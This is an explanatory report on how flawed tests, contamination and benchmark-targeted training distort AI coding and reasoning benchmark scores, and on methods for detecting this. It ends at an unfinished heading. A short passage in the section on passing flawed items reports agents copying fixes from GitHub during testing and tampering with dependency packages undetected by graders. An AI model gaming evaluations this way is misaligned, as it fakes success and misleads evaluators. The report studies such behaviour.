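Before OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it audited the 138 of 500 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 items (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

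In 49 of the items, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one solution. One item from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, requires diagrams that show a program's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 items, the tests were too wide because they covered features the description left out. An item from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but the developers' original change fixed three, and the tests check all three. The other seven items had miscellaneous flaws.

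OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended instead. Leading models' scores on the 731 public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 items. AI agents then examined these items with access to each project's code, so they could check whether the surrounding files resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher reviewed the agents' findings and counted 200 broken items (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged item, identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation, on July 8, 2026 according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

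Most of the flaws, including overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, can make a correct solution fail. Low-coverage tests instead let incomplete solutions pass because they check too little. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items, and the agents did in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the benchmark, broadly agrees with these figures. It repaired 391 items and discarded 89. About half of these 480 items had faults in the grading software or the test environment. Another 156, or 21% of the benchmark, had tests that went beyond the instructions or contradicted them, and 34 had insufficient tests. The tests for one discarded item would have passed a data cache that never stored or returned anything. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 items that remained, so flawed items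 had probably hidden a good deal of ability, although models may have remembered some of the original fixes, which were still public.

Tests that check too little are common enough to affect scores. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit that looked for extra tests to expose faults in passing solutions. The audit refuted 61 of 805 passes on SWE-bench Verified, lowering the success rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro it refuted 219 of 751, lowering the rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. Flawed items can therefore give a model points for faulty work as well as deny it points for correct work.

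### The clean ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

If f of a benchmark's n items reject correct solutions, a fully capable model that fails all of them will score

clean ceiling = (n − f) / n

SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, of which 82 are flawed, so a model that solved every sound item and none of the flawed ones would score 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI made its announcement was 80.9%, only 13 or 14 items lower. Progress could have slowed simply because the leading models had few sound items left to solve.

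Less than two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. That is 469.5 items per run. Even if the model solved every sound item, the number of flawed items it passed must have been at least

469.5 − 418 = 51.5

This is 63% of the flawed items. If Mythos Preview failed any sound items, it passed even more of the flawed ones.

Models have also exceeded the clean ceiling of SWE-Bench Pro, where the top score is 80.3%. Low-coverage tests do not lower the ceiling, since correct solutions still pass them. The other flaws found in the engineers' review imply that 24.7% of the items can reject correct solutions, which puts the ceiling at 75.3%. The agents' review implies a ceiling of 76.7%.

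The figure of 82 flawed items in SWE-bench Verified is probably too low, because OpenAI looked only at items that were difficult for o3. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500. They gave two language models the description and tests for each item, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the item only if both answered no. In a trial on items that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

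The two models flagged 117 items in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that passed every other item and none of these would score 76.6%. To reach its reported score, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 86 of the flagged items in a typical run, or about 74%. The 30 best public submissions passed an average of only 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the others, which works out to about 75% overall. At least half of Mythos Preview's lead over these submissions therefore came from flagged items, whose tests can reject correct work.

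Faulty items and tight time limits hold down scores on other benchmarks too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When Anthropic used corrected versions of the tasks and allowed about four times as long to complete them, the model scored 92.1%. Because both changes were made together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

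### How a model can pass a flawed item

One explanation is recall, as with GPT-5.2 and Django's `edit_only` parameter. Anthropic also found signs of recall in Mythos Preview. On one SWE-bench item, the model worked out and tested its own solution, but its final patch contained the same helper functions as the developers' fix.

A model can also find the answer during the test. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues discovered that a leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 solved items. When they blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those items. Some agents tampered with the software packages their code depended on, and the original grading system did not detect it. The way researchers count such behavior can greatly change a result. Notes from the Circus reports an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which measures how long a task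 AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Aggarwal and Hu found four items whose tests required one particular choice, such as an exact error message or a fixed list order, yet nearly all of the top submissions passed. Good judgement could also explain this without contamination, because a programmer who reads a project's code will often choose the same name, error message or ordering as its developers. For example, Pylint already had a function called `get_visibility`, so `get_annotation` would be a reasonable guess.

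Finally, models may still be able to pass some of these flawed tests, because a test that rejects many correct fixes can accept many others. OpenAI described its 82 items as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have passed some of them in a few of its 64 runs.

Regrading failed patches gives a rough estimate of how high a model could score by guessing the hidden requirements well. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged items, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. If all of those were correct, the submissions had produced about 2,400 correct fixes for flagged items, and the original tests had accepted 45% of them. A model that fixed every item correctly and matched the hidden requirements at the same rate would score about 87%.

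This estimate may be too low, because wrong fixes can also pass loosened tests. On items that neither judge had flagged, 29% of rejected patches passed once Claude had to loosen the tests. Subtracting 29 points from the 61% raises the estimate to about 91%, which is still below 93.9%. Mythos Preview must have been better than the earlier submissions at anticipating what the tests required, or been helped by recalling answers or finding them during the test.

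More detailed experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could run the model without internet access and see which flawed items it still passes. One Django item, for example, requires a date-entry field that doesn't crash when someone submits an enormous number, but its tests accept only the text "0-0-0" as the result. Passing many items with such arbitrary requirements would point to recall. Researchers could also test the model on equally strict items from after its training cutoff, where good judgement should work about as well but recall would not help. To find out whether an item's tests can be passed at all, they could ask programmers who have never seen the original fix to solve it. Dan and colleagues checked their rewritten instructions this way and kept a revision only if the programmer's solution passed.

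### Training for the test

Benchmark-targeted training can raise a score even if every item is sound. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". Some developers include question-and-answer examples in a model's main training data. Others try several data mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark results. The paper argues that these practices, though not cheating, make comparisons between models misleading.

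They tested 56 base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. The two main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Since larger models trained on more text usually score higher, the researchers had to compare older and newer models at the same amount of training computation, C. They estimated C as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of training tokens, then fitted the equation

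A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the amount of computation at which models begin to beat chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. The researchers chose that date because developers' technical reports began to mention this kind of training in late 2023.

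The newer models were ahead by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark. The researchers also gave the extra training to copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead, and these gaps also disappeared once both groups had trained on the same material.

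The researchers changed the format of the test to check whether memorized questions could explain the newer models' lead. An MMLU prompt normally includes four answers, and the model picks one. In the cloze format they used instead, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Cloze is the usual format for two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

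| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format (points) | Gap in multiple-choice format (points) | Multiple-choice gap after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in both formats, so a model that had memorized their content should have an advantage in either. The newer models had a clear advantage only in multiple choice. The older models caught up after practicing on questions from other benchmarks. That practice should not have closed the gap if the newer models had memorized the letters of the correct answers, which would help in multiple choice but not in a cloze test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

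The adjustment also removed apparent differences between model families. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Meta's Llama 2, and Pythia, a research family, had done no better than chance, but after the adjustment all three performed similarly for the same amount of training computation. Some apparently sudden gains became more gradual, too. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations, but after training on 64,000 practice examples they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰. The researchers report similar findings for 36 chat and instruction-following models and for five more benchmarks, including GPQA.

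Newer models may still be more capable than older ones, because the comparison holds computation fixed and developers have trained many newer models with far more of it. The models compared also had at most 70 billion parameters and scored well below the ceiling on MMLU. Practice can also teach a real skill, such as when a model learns to solve mathematics problems from 600,000 examples. Its ordinary score may be the right one for predicting how it will do on similar problems, but may be misleading about its ability in other kinds of work.

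Moritz Hardt, one of the paper's three authors, has since written a book about benchmarks. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the magazine, he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. The 2025 paper compares training for a benchmark to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the altitude favored runners who had trained in the mountains. The organizers did not ban mountain training, and it became common. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think banning training for a benchmark would also be futile, because nobody can reliably detect such training. They suggest giving every model the same preparation before a test. This would be difficult for the models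 at the top of most leaderboards, since outside researchers usually cannot retrain them as they wish.

### Consequences for tests with new items

When a model's score falls on new items, the cause may be benchmark-targeted training rather than leaked answers. Suppose a developer has ten equally capable versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 94%, and releases the one that scores highest on a 198-item benchmark. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.6 points too high on average, and this advantage will disappear on new items. The real effect would usually be smaller, since versions of one model tend to fail the same items. Some models have also done worse on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart of GSM8K, without other signs that they had memorized the original.

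New items can also fail to reveal that a model's ability is narrow. A model that has practiced one format or type of question heavily will do well on fresh items of the same type, but its ability may not extend much further. Angulo and colleagues point to models that scored highly on newly written word problems, then often failed when researchers renamed the people in them, altered the numbers or added irrelevant details. Using only items from after the training cutoff would not expose this weakness, because new items can still follow a familiar pattern.

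Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of such changes before testing and reporting the scores on both versions with their margins of error. They treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence of the problem, but not proof. Altered numbers, for example, may make the arithmetic harder. Changing the answer format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, is another useful check because it leaves the questions unchanged.

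## Do scores fall on newly written matching tests?

A parallel test set consists of newly written items that match an existing benchmark in content and difficulty. If a model's score on the benchmark depends on leaked answers, the model should do worse on the parallel set, because those items didn't exist when its training ended. A model that can do the tasks should score about the same on both. Anyone who can query a model can make this comparison, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. But scores also fall when the new items are harder than the old ones, and a difference in difficulty is hard to rule out.

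### Replicating ImageNet

The method comes from image recognition. For almost ten years, researchers had compared their models on the same test images from two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and had often adjusted the models in response to the results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to find out whether the high scores would carry over. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

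Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, which cancelled out about five years of progress. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the model's error rates on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of images of each kind. The first part, the adaptivity gap, is the effect of fitting models to the particular images in the old test. The second, the distribution gap, is the effect of any difference between the two kinds of image, including difficulty. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images, too small to explain the drop.

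A single model's scores cannot separate the first two parts, so the researchers compared many models. Later models were the product of more tuning on the same test images. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost fewer points. These lines fit the results:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
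- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A slope above 1 means that models gained more than one point on the new test for each point gained on the old one. Models also regained almost exactly their original ImageNet accuracy on a test set of only the easiest new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely explanation.

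The argument from the slope is weaker near the ceiling, because a harder test lowers the score less for a model that fails few items to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model's failures nearly tripled, while the weaker model's did not quite double. The best model also fell further on the log-odds scale, by 1.06 compared with 0.78. This doesn't show that the best models had overfitted, but their smaller fall in points doesn't rule it out. The stable ranking is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on the scale.

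### How noisy matching makes a new test harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old images using selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows the object its label names. Models classify images with a high selection frequency more accurately. The researchers estimated the frequency from about ten workers per image, then chose new images so that the distribution of frequencies matched the original. By this measure, the new set was slightly easier, averaging 73% against 71% for the old one.

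Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this procedure had made the new set harder. They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads and the other fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one in 1,024 fair coins will match by landing heads all ten times, but it will still land heads only half the time in later flips.

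The same thing happened with the images:

1. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so most had a high true selection frequency. The new candidates from Flickr included many more unclear or mislabeled photos.
2. Ten workers give only a rough estimate. An image with a true frequency of 60% will get eight or more votes out of ten about one time in six.
3. Since the Flickr pool had so many poor images, many of the candidates that reached eight votes had been lucky. Original images with eight votes were more likely to have been unlucky.
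4. Matching on the number of votes therefore paired overrated new images with underrated old ones. The new images were harder than they looked, and the models' accuracy fell.

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out a simple model of the bias. If the true frequencies follow beta distributions (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1), with parameters α and β for the Flickr pool and α + 1 and β for the original images, then matching with n workers per image produces a mixture:

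new set = n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture has the quality of the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, this share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

To measure the bias, the researchers had 40 new workers look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images' apparent two-point advantage became a 4.5-point disadvantage. They found the same bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with only five workers' votes, models lost 14 points instead of 12. Workers whose votes weren't used in the matching also gave the chosen images average selection frequencies two or three points lower than workers whose votes were used.

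Engstrom and colleagues estimated how the models would have done if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but these measurements were still somewhat noisy. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. Most of the original drop therefore came from the matching. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting or from harmless differences between the images.

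Replicating a language benchmark carries the same risk if the replicators write many candidate questions, have a few people try each one, and keep those with the right success rate. The selected questions will tend to be harder than the old ones if the candidates were harder on average, and easier if the candidates were easier. An easier set could hide a real effect of contamination. A good safeguard is to measure the success rate on the finished set again, using people who had no part in the selection.

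### GSM1k and the language models of 2024

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models were scoring above 95% by June 2024. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, commissioned a matching test of 1,205 problems called GSM1k.

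People wrote every problem and were told not to use language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved them without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only the 1,419 on which both answers agreed. A further audit left 1,375. The researchers then discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per final problem.

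Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally difficult. In the first, 19 people who had not written any of the problems saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, and the difference from the 20% expected from guessing is small enough that it could be due to chance. However, this test shows only that the problems look alike, and problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty.

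For the second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±0.8 problems, if the two sets of sessions were independent. Speed is also only an indirect measure of error rate.

The third check used two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B. They are good controls because their training data predates GSM8K, so they cannot have memorized it. Neither showed much difference between the sets, but both were very weak at mathematics, so their scores had little room to fall.

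Among the newer models, the largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and release. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

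An early summary by Zhang and colleagues, still on Scale AI's website, gives a maximum drop of 13 points. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference gives 8, which is the figure to use.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone, so they lean towards thinking that a sufficiently capable model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. This supports the view that exposure need not raise a strong model's score.

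Several of the strongest models, especially in the Claude family, scored slightly higher on GSM1k. The new problems may be easier, as the timed test suggested, or they may contain fewer mistakes. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite an error rate of 5% for GSM8K. At that rate, a model that hadn't seen the answers would score at most 95% on GSM8K, but could reach 99% on a matching test with errors in only 1% of its problems. Leaked answers could then raise a fully capable model's GSM8K score by as much as four points without the comparison showing a drop. A fair comparison therefore needs to account for differences in error rate as well as difficulty.

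These results cover models from 2024 and are not evidence that later models have clean GSM8K scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a recent Baidu model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems together with their reference answers, none of which were in its prompt. GSM1k would not be a fresh test for such a model either, because Scale AI's *gsm1k* is now a public dataset on Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish it by June 2025. They did hold back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked while they were testing models over the internet.

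### Familiarity with the text and the size of the drop

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorization explained the drops. Language models assign a probability to each token given the ones before it, and they tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. For models that made these probabilities available, the researchers calculated the average log-likelihood of the GSM8K test set per character:

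(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by c makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. If memorization caused the drops, models with higher log-likelihoods should lose more on GSM1k.

They did, but the relationship was loose. The paper's analysis reports a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03), while its abstract labels the same number r². A correlation of 0.36 would mean that one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. An r² of 0.36 would mean that it accounts for 36%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. The correlation is more likely to be 0.36, because the paper also reports a value of 0.29 for Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings. A rank correlation of 0.36 usually comes with a τ of about 0.24, and one of 0.6 with a τ of about 0.42.

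Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but a fairly low log-likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scores each step of a solution and had learned from synthetic examples. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems correctly, even if the problems were never in the training data. The Llemma models had high log-likelihoods but almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it, which apparently did not raise the scores.

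Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest log-likelihood of any model and its instruction-following version had the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Later training can evidently change the probability a model assigns to a text without much changing how well it does on new problems. Log-likelihood is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model was trained on the text.

### Altered items

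Changing existing items takes less work than writing new ones. In April 2026, Anthropic staff manually altered 100 items from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The company had searched its training data and found most of the benchmark's questions with their answers, even though it had filtered out the images, and it wanted to see how much this mattered. The staff might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest, or for a different label. Each change altered the correct answer but kept the difficulty roughly the same.

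Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on this "remix" than on the original versions of the same questions. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score. A model that only recalled the old answers would have got the altered questions wrong, so the result is good evidence against heavy reliance on memorized answers. But because all three models improved, the remix may be slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorization.

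Not every benchmark allows this. MMMU-Pro contains questions with images from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites, and Anthropic found many of the images in its training data. Only the few items with charts or figures were easy to alter without changing their difficulty, and those were not representative of the rest. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of its results.

Altered items also share much of their content with the originals, so a model that has seen the originals may still have an advantage. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much of this advantage remains. In each of 2,048 programming tasks, a model had to choose one of four values to insert into a database query or a Python program. Nothing in the task indicated which value was right, so a model without inside information could only guess.

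Singh trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, one on the correct values for half of the tasks and the other on the correct values for the rest. Accuracy on each task could then be compared between a version trained on its answer and one that wasn't, which removes any difference in difficulty. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Singh then repeated the test with reworded tasks and with restructured ones, which had a different database layout or programming interface but an equivalent solution.

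| Version of the tasks | Average gain from exposure (points) | Share of the original gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.33 | 100% |
| Reworded | 6.28 | 99% |
| Restructured | 4.05 | 64% |

A researcher who compared only the original and reworded scores would miss nearly all of the inflation. Restructured tasks would reveal only about a third of it. Newly written tasks would reveal all of it, because the memorized values would not help. The experiment is artificial because each record appeared 32 times in the training examples and the answers were arbitrary. The correct value also stayed the same in every version, so the CharXiv remix, which changed the answers, is a stricter test in this respect.

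In some other tests, scores have fallen sharply on altered items. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a repeat of the comparison between the original and altered tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper's explanation is that models may overfit to familiar tasks and do worse when the details change.

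This is plausible, but the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points don't directly measure inflation, because the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE was public would help separate the two explanations. If that model also lost about 15 points, the altered tasks would simply be harder. If it lost nothing, the case for overfitting would be much stronger, though the cause could still be benchmark-targeted training rather than leaked test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides direct evidence of leaks by showing that models reproduce test items exactly without having them in the prompt.

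### New tests that do not match the old ones

Language models can now write test items, which makes new benchmarks much cheaper. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that generates questions from documents. To test it, the researchers recreated seven MMLU subjects and gave both versions to eight models. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score on both versions.

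The identical order is evidence against large differences in contamination among these eight models. If one of them owed much of its MMLU score to leaked answers, it should have dropped below models that gained less from them. But a model could gain several points from leaked answers without changing rank if the next model up scored far enough above it, and the ranking would also stay the same if all eight models had gained equally. Results for individual subjects were much less consistent, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 across the 56 combinations of model and subject, so a matching test for a single subject could easily mislead.

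Islam and colleagues used AI to write harder benchmarks in machine learning and finance from textbooks. One model builds a chain of reasoning from the ideas in a chapter, then writes a question that requires it. A second model checks each step and sends faulty questions back for repair. When experts solved a random 10% of the questions, they found errors in 3% of the machine learning sample and none in the finance samples. These error rates are lower than in many human-written tests, so the same method should be able to produce reliable parallel sets. These benchmarks are not parallel sets themselves, because the researchers kept only difficult questions. A model asked for new items may also reproduce ones it has memorized.

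A lower score on a new test is weak evidence of contamination unless the new test has been matched to the old one. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks. But the best model at the time, GPT-5.5, solved only 70% of DeepSWE, and a hard enough test will reduce a weaker model's score to zero even if its other scores are genuine.

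### How many items a comparison needs

A comparison must also have enough items to detect the drop. Let p₁ be a model's success rate on items like the old ones and p₂ its rate on items like the new ones. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing this by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 430 items per set.

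In each row of this table, the model's failure rate doubles:

| Old items | New items | Fall in log-odds | Items needed per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.81 | about 200 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.75 | about 430 |
| 97.5% | 95% | 0.72 | about 900 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.70 | about 2,300 |

The fall in log-odds is nearly the same throughout, so the four errors would look almost equally serious in a risk regression on that scale. But scores closer to the ceiling are harder to check, and detecting the last error takes more than ten times as many items as detecting the first.

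By this standard, the CharXiv remix is small. Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the full benchmark without tools. A comparison of two unrelated sets of 100 items would reliably detect only a fall of at least about 16 points from that level. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, estimates Mythos Preview's scores from Anthropic's chart as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the remix. If the sets were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 8 points to a gain of 12.

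The sets are related, however, since every altered item has an original to go with it. This helps because a model usually passes or fails both versions, and only the items on which the results differ carry information. If b is the share of items a model passes only in the original form and c is the share it passes only in the altered form, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

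Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% with b = 6% and c = 1% takes about 220 pairs, half as many as with unrelated sets. For the remix, if c were 2%, pairing would lower the smallest fall it could reliably detect from 16 points to about 11. With one attempt at each item, a model would have to pass at least six items only in the original form, and none only in the altered form, for the fall to be statistically significant. The remix is therefore good evidence against an inflation of 15 points or more, but it could easily miss one of 3 or 4 points.

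Newly written items remove the benefit of memorized answers, but they require larger samples because they have no originals to pair with. Altering existing items allows smaller samples but may leave part of the inflation in place. GSM1k was large enough to detect a fall of about 3 points from a score of 95%, assuming it was as difficult as GSM8K. That assumption matters less when many models are tested on the same new items, since extra difficulty should affect all of them to some degree. The drops in the Phi and Mistral families are convincing mainly because other models' scores did not fall on the same test.

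Many of the benchmarks now near the ceiling are much smaller than GSM8K. With a parallel set of 198 items for GPQA Diamond, researchers could reliably detect a fall from Mythos Preview's 94.5% only if it were at least about 8 points. Adding more new items would lower that threshold, but because the original benchmark has only 198 items, even an unlimited number of perfectly matched questions would lower it only to about 4.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points between the first and fourth of the leading models in April 2026.

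## Do scores fall on items published after training ended?

Writing a parallel test set is expensive, and its makers then have to show that the new items are as hard as the old ones. Contests, exams and the news regularly produce new items anyway. Researchers can sort these by date and compare a model's score on items from before its training cutoff with its score on later ones, which is called a time split. As with a parallel test set, a model that depends on leaked answers should do worse on the later items.

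In 2026 comparisons of items published before and after training ended, scores fell sharply on questions about future events, but not consistently on professional questions, research tasks or programming problems.

### Early results on programming problems

Programming contests suit this method because every problem has a date and software can check the answers. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy problems from before 2021 that it was given from the contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. In 2024, Jain, Han and colleagues released LiveCodeBench, which dates every problem so that anyone can score a model on the later ones alone. They found that DeepSeek's coding models, which were released shortly after August 2023, did much worse on problems published after that month.

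Leaked answers were a likely cause of such large drops, but those models are long out of date. Later comparisons, such as the one in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, are harder to interpret because the newer items may just be more difficult.

### Correcting for changes in difficulty

A second model can show how much the difficulty changed. Suppose model A's training cutoff falls between an earlier and a later batch of items, while model B's cutoff precedes both. Leaked answers can help A on the earlier batch only, and cannot help B at all. A change in difficulty affects both models. On the log-odds scale, a simple description of each score is

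log-odds of success = a − d + λE

Here a is the model's ability, d is the batch's difficulty, and λ is the benefit of exposure. E is 1 if the batch came out before the model's cutoff and 0 if it came out afterwards. A's score falls by the increase in difficulty plus λ, and B's falls only by the increase in difficulty, so subtracting B's drop from A's leaves λ. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

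| | Earlier batch | Later batch | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Model B | 70% | 66% | 4 | 0.18 |
| Excess drop for A | | | 6 | 0.63 |

The choice of scale matters when scores are near 100%. Subtracting points assumes that harder items alone would have lowered A's score from 90% to 86%, so exposure accounts for 6 of the 10 points A lost. Subtracting log-odds assumes that harder items alone would have lowered it only to about 88.2%, because the same change in log-odds is fewer points near 100%. Exposure then accounts for about 8 of the 10 points.

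On either scale, the method assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally, which can fail if the later items require recent knowledge. B's training ended earlier, so it may lose more on those items than A does, which would hide part of the benefit of leaked answers. Using several comparison models makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one. The estimate also combines the sampling errors of four scores, so reliably detecting a 6-point excess in this example would take about 1,500 items per batch if the errors were independent.

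### Forecasting questions

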